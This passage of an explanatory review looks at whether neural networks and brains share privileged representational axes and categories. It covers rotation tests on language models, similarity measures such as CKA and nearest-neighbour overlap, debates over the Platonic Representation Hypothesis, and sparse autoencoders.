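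In Network Dissection (2017), David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues replaced visual inspection with a count. They compared the parts of each picture that activated a unit with regions people had labelled as objects, materials, colours and so on. They then counted the concepts that at least one unit matched well. Randomly rotating the layer made this number much lower, although the layer still held the same information.

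The two findings are compatible, because random directions can pick out recognisable pictures even if the network's own units match human labels more often. But the number of matches depends on the list of labels, so we can't use it to tell whether the units would stand out to someone with other concepts.

### The same axes in different brains and networks

One test for privileged axes that doesn't use human labels is whether the same axes recur in separate systems. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that they do, for several kinds of brain data and for networks trained on pictures or sounds. The axes matched between individual people or animals, between networks with different designs and training goals, and between brains and networks that process the same sense.

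Khosla and colleagues also report that with these axes, fewer neurons need to be active and later neurons need less wiring to read the information. Both advantages depend on the axes, since rotating a code that uses one active neuron would usually spread the activity over many.

Artificial networks develop units selective for particular classes without any information about what matters to people, so the importance of faces, places and food may not fully explain the brain's axes. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested whether the axes help networks perform better, given constraints such as the ReLU. They trained 180 networks to classify small pictures into ten classes, and also rewarded them for matching the axes of a reference network or for avoiding them. For every layer they tested, the networks that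 matched the reference were more accurate, and the gap was wider in deeper layers.

This supports the idea that the axes are useful, but the gap could have other causes. Imitating a trained network gives a network extra information about the task, while having to avoid matching one adds a constraint. The measure of matching also depends on the overall geometry, not just the axes. Comparing the imitators with networks that had to match only the reference's distances would separate these effects better.

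### Language models and the optimiser

Many language models have a residual stream, a running list of numbers that each block of the network takes as input and adds to. ReLU and similar functions act on units inside the blocks, not directly on the residual stream, so we might expect the stream's axes to be arbitrary rather than privileged.

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested this on 12 language models in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They gave two models the same 627 sentences, paired each unit in one model with the most strongly correlated unit in the other, and checked the pairs on held-out sentences. Then they randomly rotated the axes and repeated the matching.

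The average correlation was 0.27 on the original axes and 0.25 after rotation. The drop was small, about 8%, but it occurred in all 12 pairs of models. So most of the match comes from the geometry that rotation preserves, and a little comes from the axes.

Rotation also made the models match brain scans of people reading less closely. The average correlation with activity in the brain's language areas fell from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. All 12 models did worse in both.

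One test examined categories directly, using phrases such as "Consider caterpillars, and other insects" and versions that ended in a wrong category, such as "gems". Whether the category was right correlated more strongly with the best single unit on the original axes than with the best rotated axis. The difference averaged 0.046, and the original axes did better in 10 of the 12 models. Readouts of features like category correctness also relied on fewer units before the rotation.

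However, the best-matching rotation did far better than the original axes on the linguistic features and on the comparison between models. Most of what the models encode about categories is therefore spread across units, and de Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical". They note that in vision networks and the brain's sensory areas, the original axes come much closer to the best possible ones.

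The preference for certain axes seems to develop mostly during training. De Varda and colleagues tracked models of five sizes as they trained and compared pairs that started from different random weights. The advantage of the original axes over rotated ones averaged 0.003 at the start, too little to distinguish from zero, and 0.014 at the end. Most of the growth came late, after the models had trained on about 60 billion words and word pieces.

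Adam, the optimiser that adjusts the weights in many language models, may help fix the axes. Ordinary gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the error signal, so rotating the axes doesn't change the direction it moves in. Adam rescales the change to each weight separately, so its direction depends on the axes. If the signal for two weights is (3, 0.1), Adam's first step changes both by almost the same amount, in the direction (1, 1). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the signal becomes (2.05, 2.19), and Adam again moves along (1, 1) on the new axes. That is (1.41, 0) on the old axes, a different direction from the first step.

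De Varda and colleagues suggest that if an axis of the residual stream gets most of its input from a few units inside the blocks, where the nonlinear functions do fix the axes, it may come to respond to the same things as those units. They also cite earlier work that identifies the Adam optimiser as a possible cause, but they didn't test this explanation by training models with a different optimiser.

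Breaking the symmetry between axes doesn't by itself make a network put one concept on each axis. Warmuth and colleagues confirm that the usual version of Adam isn't rotation-invariant, although a fuller, rarely used version would be. But in their simple regression problems, Adam was drawn away from solutions that rely on few features and learned the noise before the signal. A language model is far more complicated than a regression with one relevant feature, so this result may not conflict with the sparser read-outs that de Varda and colleagues observed. It's still unclear how Adam would produce those read-outs.

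## Do separately trained networks find the same categories?

If the world fixes the clusters, networks that start from different random weights should find similar ones, even if their axes don't match. Recent studies suggest that networks agree fairly well on broad groupings but less well on how things are arranged in detail. The evidence that they also share axes is mixed. The results depend heavily on how researchers measure agreement, which they have argued about for most of 2026.

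### What counts as agreement?

Suppose two networks encode the same four pictures. The first places them at the four corners of our rectangle. The second uses the same rectangle, either rotated by 45 degrees or stretched to twice its length along the second axis. We can compare the networks in several ways.

One-to-one matching assigns each unit in one network to a unit in the other and measures how strongly their responses correlate. Reordering or rescaling the units doesn't change the result, but rotating the activation space can.

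Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares pictures instead of units. Let Kᵢⱼ be the dot product of pictures i and j in the first network, measured from the average picture, and let Lᵢⱼ be the same for the second network. Then, summing over all pairs,

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

Rotating a network's representations, or scaling them equally in every direction, doesn't change the score. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a related method from neuroscience, measures the distances between each network's representations of the same inputs, then correlates the two sets of distances.

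A linear fit approximates each unit in one network with a weighted sum of the units in the other, so invertible linear changes don't affect it. The result can depend on which network is used to predict the other, and *On Affine Homotopy between Language Encoders* (2024) describes this kind of similarity as fundamentally asymmetric. For example, a linear fit can perfectly predict a network that encodes only weight from one that encodes weight and muzzle length, but not the reverse.

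Nearest-neighbour overlap measures what share of each picture's k closest pictures are the same in both networks. It uses only the order of the distances.

| Measure | Second network rotated | Second axis doubled |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching (average correlation, ignoring sign) | 0.69 | 1 |
| CKA | 1 | 0.80 |
| Linear fit | 1 | 1 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap (k = 1) | 1 | 0 |

As we saw, doubling the second axis changes the tightest clusters. One-to-one matching and the linear fit don't detect this at all, and CKA still gives 0.80. The overlap of nearest neighbours detects it, but can stay the same when the distance between clusters changes. If two dogs are 1 apart and two cats are 1 apart, their nearest neighbours are the same whether the dogs are 2 or 100 away from the cats.

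### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks trained on different data and for different goals are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

They first compared 78 vision models by finding each picture's ten nearest neighbours among 1,000 photographs of places. Models that solved more of 19 test tasks had more of these neighbours in common.

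Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They tested whether pictures that a vision model places close together, such as a poodle and a terrier, have captions that a language model also places close together. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the overlap reached only 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.1 shared neighbours. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference. CKA, which they tried first, showed only a very weak trend.

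"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why separately trained networks converge: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are better at finding the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions.

They also show mathematically how convergence could happen in an idealised world. Some networks learn by predicting which things occur together. For two things a and b, the dot product of their positions then approaches, up to a constant,

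log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

If dogs appear in 10% of scenes, leads in 5% and both in 4%, they appear together 0.04/0.005 = 8 times as often as they would if they appeared independently, so dogs and leads get a high dot product. If every event produces exactly one picture and one caption, and no two events share either, pictures and captions have the same co-occurrence probabilities. A network trained on either would learn the same dot products.

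These dot products fix the distances, but they don't fix the axes, and neither do the odd-one-out choices. So if the argument is right, networks will share groupings but not axes, even in this ideal world.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real pictures and captions don't match one to one. A picture can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a short caption leaves out most of a picture. In their tests, more detailed captions increased the agreement.

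### How much agreement is due to chance?

Two networks can get a high CKA score without having anything in common. Two tables of unrelated random numbers, each with n rows for pictures and d columns for units, have a CKA of about d/(n + d), which is 0.5 when n and d are both 1,024. Real layers usually vary in fewer independent ways, so their chance scores are lower, but wider networks still tend to score higher.

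Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which also favors deeper networks. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, while two 40-layer networks have 1,600, so the deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, then repeating the whole comparison. This gives a threshold τ that scores rarely exceed by chance. For a measure with a maximum of 1, a raw score s becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

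They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks increasingly agree on which things are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They say the trend in CKA "largely disappears", which may be too strong given the remaining correlation of 0.45.

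### Ten neighbours out of how many?

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also questioned the evidence from nearest neighbours, by comparing a vision model and a language model on larger and larger pools of pictures and captions. The overlap between the two models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 in a pool of 1,024 to 0.008 in a pool of 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept much more of their agreement.

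The overlap between two models' nearest neighbours depends on the size of the pool. Suppose both models place dogs closer to one another than to any other picture, but order the dogs independently. If 11 of 1,024 pictures show dogs, each dog's ten nearest neighbours are the other ten dogs in both models, so the overlap for dogs is 1. A pool of 15 million with the same share of dogs contains about 161,000 of them, and the expected overlap is only about 0.00006, although both models still group exactly the same pictures together as dogs.

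When Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours to 1% of the pool, the overlap stayed stable. This weakens the claim that vision and language models are approaching one representation, but hardly affects the claim that they share broad categories. A vision model might place a poodle near other dogs in the same pose, while a language model places its caption near other captions about poodles, and both could still group all the dogs together.

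Koepke and colleagues also used RSA to compare models on pictures from 1,000 labelled categories. When they averaged each category's pictures, the score between vision and language models was 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. For the full set of distances, agreement between vision and language models was only 51–58% of that between vision models. The researchers conclude that the models share coarse structure but organise the details differently. Agreement within single categories fits this conclusion less well, because it was 77–85% of the level between vision models, roughly as good as for the category averages.

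Longer captions improved agreement between language and vision models only up to about 100–250 words. Among earlier language models, better ones agreed more closely with vision models. Among recent ones, this trend did not continue for scores on reasoning tests, though it partly continued for scores on tests of language prediction and common sense.

### Are the critics measuring different things?

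*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates agreement about relationships from agreement about distances. It compares networks' neighbours and also their minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the points. Single-linkage clustering joins groups along these links, so two networks with the same tree and the same order of link lengths would produce the same groups at every level.

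But two models' trees may match mostly because the models share nearest neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that every such tree contains the link from each point to its nearest neighbour. For the vision and language models they studied, about 88% of the links the two trees shared were of this kind.

Shi and colleagues argue that the studies seem to conflict partly because some use stricter tests than others. Matching distances guarantee matching neighbours, but two networks can have the same neighbours at different distances.

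Shi and colleagues also dispute parts of both critiques. Correcting for the best match across all layers can remove too much, because one layer with a high chance score can raise the threshold for the whole network. In one family of language models, this correction turned a trend of 0.68 in CKA into −0.85. When they compared fixed layers, either the middle or final ones, corrected CKA still rose with the size of the language model, so they consider it an open question whether networks converge on the same distances. They attribute the collapse in large pools at least partly to a stricter test, since the ten nearest neighbours are much closer in a large pool.

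### Shared worlds or shared data?

Separately trained networks could agree because their training data reflects a human view of the world, so even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the world alone fixes the categories. People choose what to photograph, usually put the dog in the middle of the picture, design cameras to suit human eyes, and write the captions. A learner with other senses or at another scale might divide the world differently.

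Networks also share designs. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones, and attributes the agreement that remains after training to shared architecture and shared data. This is a good reason to be cautious about raw scores, but it doesn't show that training makes categories less alike. An untrained network can preserve similarities already present in its input, such as two sentences sharing most of their words, without grouping poodles with terriers.

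In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three language models with similar designs had higher CKA scores with one another than with a model of a different design. Design predicted agreement better than the training organisation or data source did. Nearest-neighbour overlap didn't show this division, so the models may differ more in distances than in groupings.

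*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) emphasises that agreement between networks also depends on the test data. Meaningful agreement is hardly possible on pictures unlike any in the training data, and agreement is easier to reach on a mixture of dogs and teapots than on 1,000 poodles.

Philosophers have challenged the inference that networks agree because they represent the same reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the reported agreement may reflect spurious correlations. Neighbour overlap is well above the chance level found by shuffling the captions, which addresses the simplest version of this worry but can't rule out biases common to both kinds of data. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different networks share structure but rejects the Platonic explanation. It argues that the reality Huh and colleagues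 describe isn't a representation, so representations can't converge on it.

A stronger test would compare learners that get their data from very different instruments. The DNA studies of dogs and wolves come closer, because sequencing doesn't depend on how a dog looks in a photograph. People still chose which animals to sequence, though.

### When would networks share axes?

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) give conditions under which networks that match after a linear transformation must also match unit by unit. They call the linear match weak alignment and the unit-by-unit match strong alignment. In strong alignment, each unit in one network corresponds to a single unit in the other, though their scales may differ.

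The argument relies on the ReLU's bend at zero. Suppose one network has a unit that computes ReLU(x), and the other has one that computes ReLU((x + y)/√2). The first unit's output bends where x = 0, and the second's where x + y = 0. A next layer that uses these outputs bends in the same places. A linear map can rotate or stretch that layer, but it can't move a bend to different inputs. So if the networks match linearly both before and after this step, the units they use must bend in the same places and therefore match.

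Suppose the first network's layer has d units, and a network of this design needs at least m units in that layer to solve the task. Then at least m/d of the layer's units have a counterpart in the second network. For example, if the layer has 1,000 units and the task requires at least 600, at least 60% of them have a counterpart.

A second theorem starts with a linear match at only the final layer and works backwards, showing that the units in earlier layers generally match too. The two theorems rest on several assumptions:

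- The networks solve the same task and use the ReLU or a smooth version of it.
- The task makes real use of the units. For a ReLU, some inputs must fall on each side of zero, and the next layer must use the result.
- For the second theorem, the layers are minimal, meaning that they contain no redundant units.
- The second theorem also excludes a set of exceptional weights. Random weights would almost never fall in this set, but training doesn't choose weights at random.

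Both theorems have approximate versions for networks that don't match exactly. Yamins and Nayebi think real networks may use a moderate or large share of their units, but they don't measure this share, and they leave testing whether networks are minimal to future work.

Yamins and Nayebi cite mixed evidence from networks trained to recognise pictures. A linear map can predict one network's activations from another's well before each ReLU, but much less well after it. If every unit had a counterpart in the other network that differed only by a positive scale, the ReLU would preserve the match, so many units probably don't have one. Yamins and Nayebi attribute the drop to variation that doesn't matter for the task.

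Their theory predicts shared axes in the parts of a language model that feed into the residual stream, but not in the stream itself. This fits the small drop that de Varda and colleagues found when they rotated the residual stream.

Networks with the same axes can still group things differently. If one network has three copies of a unit and the other has only one, every unit has a counterpart. But the copies give that feature extra weight, just as measuring one feature three times did in the four-corners example. Yamins and Nayebi note that duplicates can make CKA and RSA scores differ widely between networks that do the same thing.

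### Looking for directions

A network may also have meaningful directions that don't line up with its units. Researchers look for these with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained on a layer of another network. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the layer's list of numbers h as

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction, and the amounts a are never negative and mostly zero. The set of directions is called a dictionary, and it usually has many more directions than there are units. The method assumes that most inputs have only a few of the possible features, much as Hebart's model of everyday objects did.

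If these directions were the layer's true axes, repeated training should find the same ones. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested this in 2025 by training autoencoders on the same data from the same language model, changing only the random starting weights. When each autoencoder learned about 131,000 directions, only 30% of them were shared across runs. An older type of autoencoder found the same directions more consistently than the newer type they tested.

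The features found also depend on the size of the dictionary. Patrick Leask and colleagues reported in 2025 that larger dictionaries contain some information missing from smaller ones, but also split or recombine existing features. The team could break down a direction for "Einstein" into directions such as "scientist" and "Germany".

The preference for sparse descriptions can distort a category. Suppose "dog" is the direction (1, 0), "curly" is (0, 1), and a poodle is at (1, 1). Describing the poodle with both directions takes 1 unit of each, or 2 in total. A single "poodle" direction, (0.71, 0.71), takes 1.41 units. A penalty on the total therefore favours a separate poodle direction if the dictionary has room for one, and the "dog" direction may stop responding to poodles. David Chanin and colleagues described this problem in 2024 and called it feature absorption.

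All the autoencoders in Paulo and Belrose's comparison were trained on activations from the same model, so the distances between activations, and any clusters based on them, were the same each time, and only the axes changed. The axes can still be useful, but sparsity doesn't reliably single out one set of them.

### Human categories in language models

Chen Shani, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues compared language models with people in *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025). They used 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments, including some by Rosch. When they clustered the models' representations of the words, the groups matched human categories better than chance. Larger models didn't always match them better, and some fairly small BERT models, an older design, did especially well.

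The models were much worse at matching people's typicality ratings, which correlated only weakly with similarity in the models. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress information more than people do and lose some finer distinctions. But their typicality test compared each item's word with the category's name, for example "robin" with "bird". A category's name needn't lie at its centre, so the test doesn't directly measure how close robins are to the average bird.

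Language models may also arrange broader and narrower categories in a regular way. In 2024, Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and colleagues studied more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that organizes words into hierarchies. They represented each category as a vector and found that the step from a broad category to a narrower one tends to be perpendicular to the broad category's vector. For example, if "animal" is (1, 0, 0), "mammal" could be (1, 1, 0) and "dog" (1, 1, 1). Each step adds detail but leaves the first coordinate, which represents "animal", unchanged.

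This pattern is weaker evidence for natural categories than it looks, because arbitrary groups can produce it too. Suppose the vectors for "poodle", "terrier", "cat" and "teapot" are all perpendicular and equally long, and each category's vector is the average of its members. The vector for the group of poodle, terrier and cat is then (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0), and the vector for the arbitrary subgroup of poodle and cat is (½, 0, ½, 0). The step from the group to the subgroup is (⅙, −⅓, ⅙, 0), which is perpendicular to the group's vector. Any other subgroup would also give a right angle, so a right angle between "mammal" and the step to "dog" can't by itself show that the model represents dogs as a natural group.
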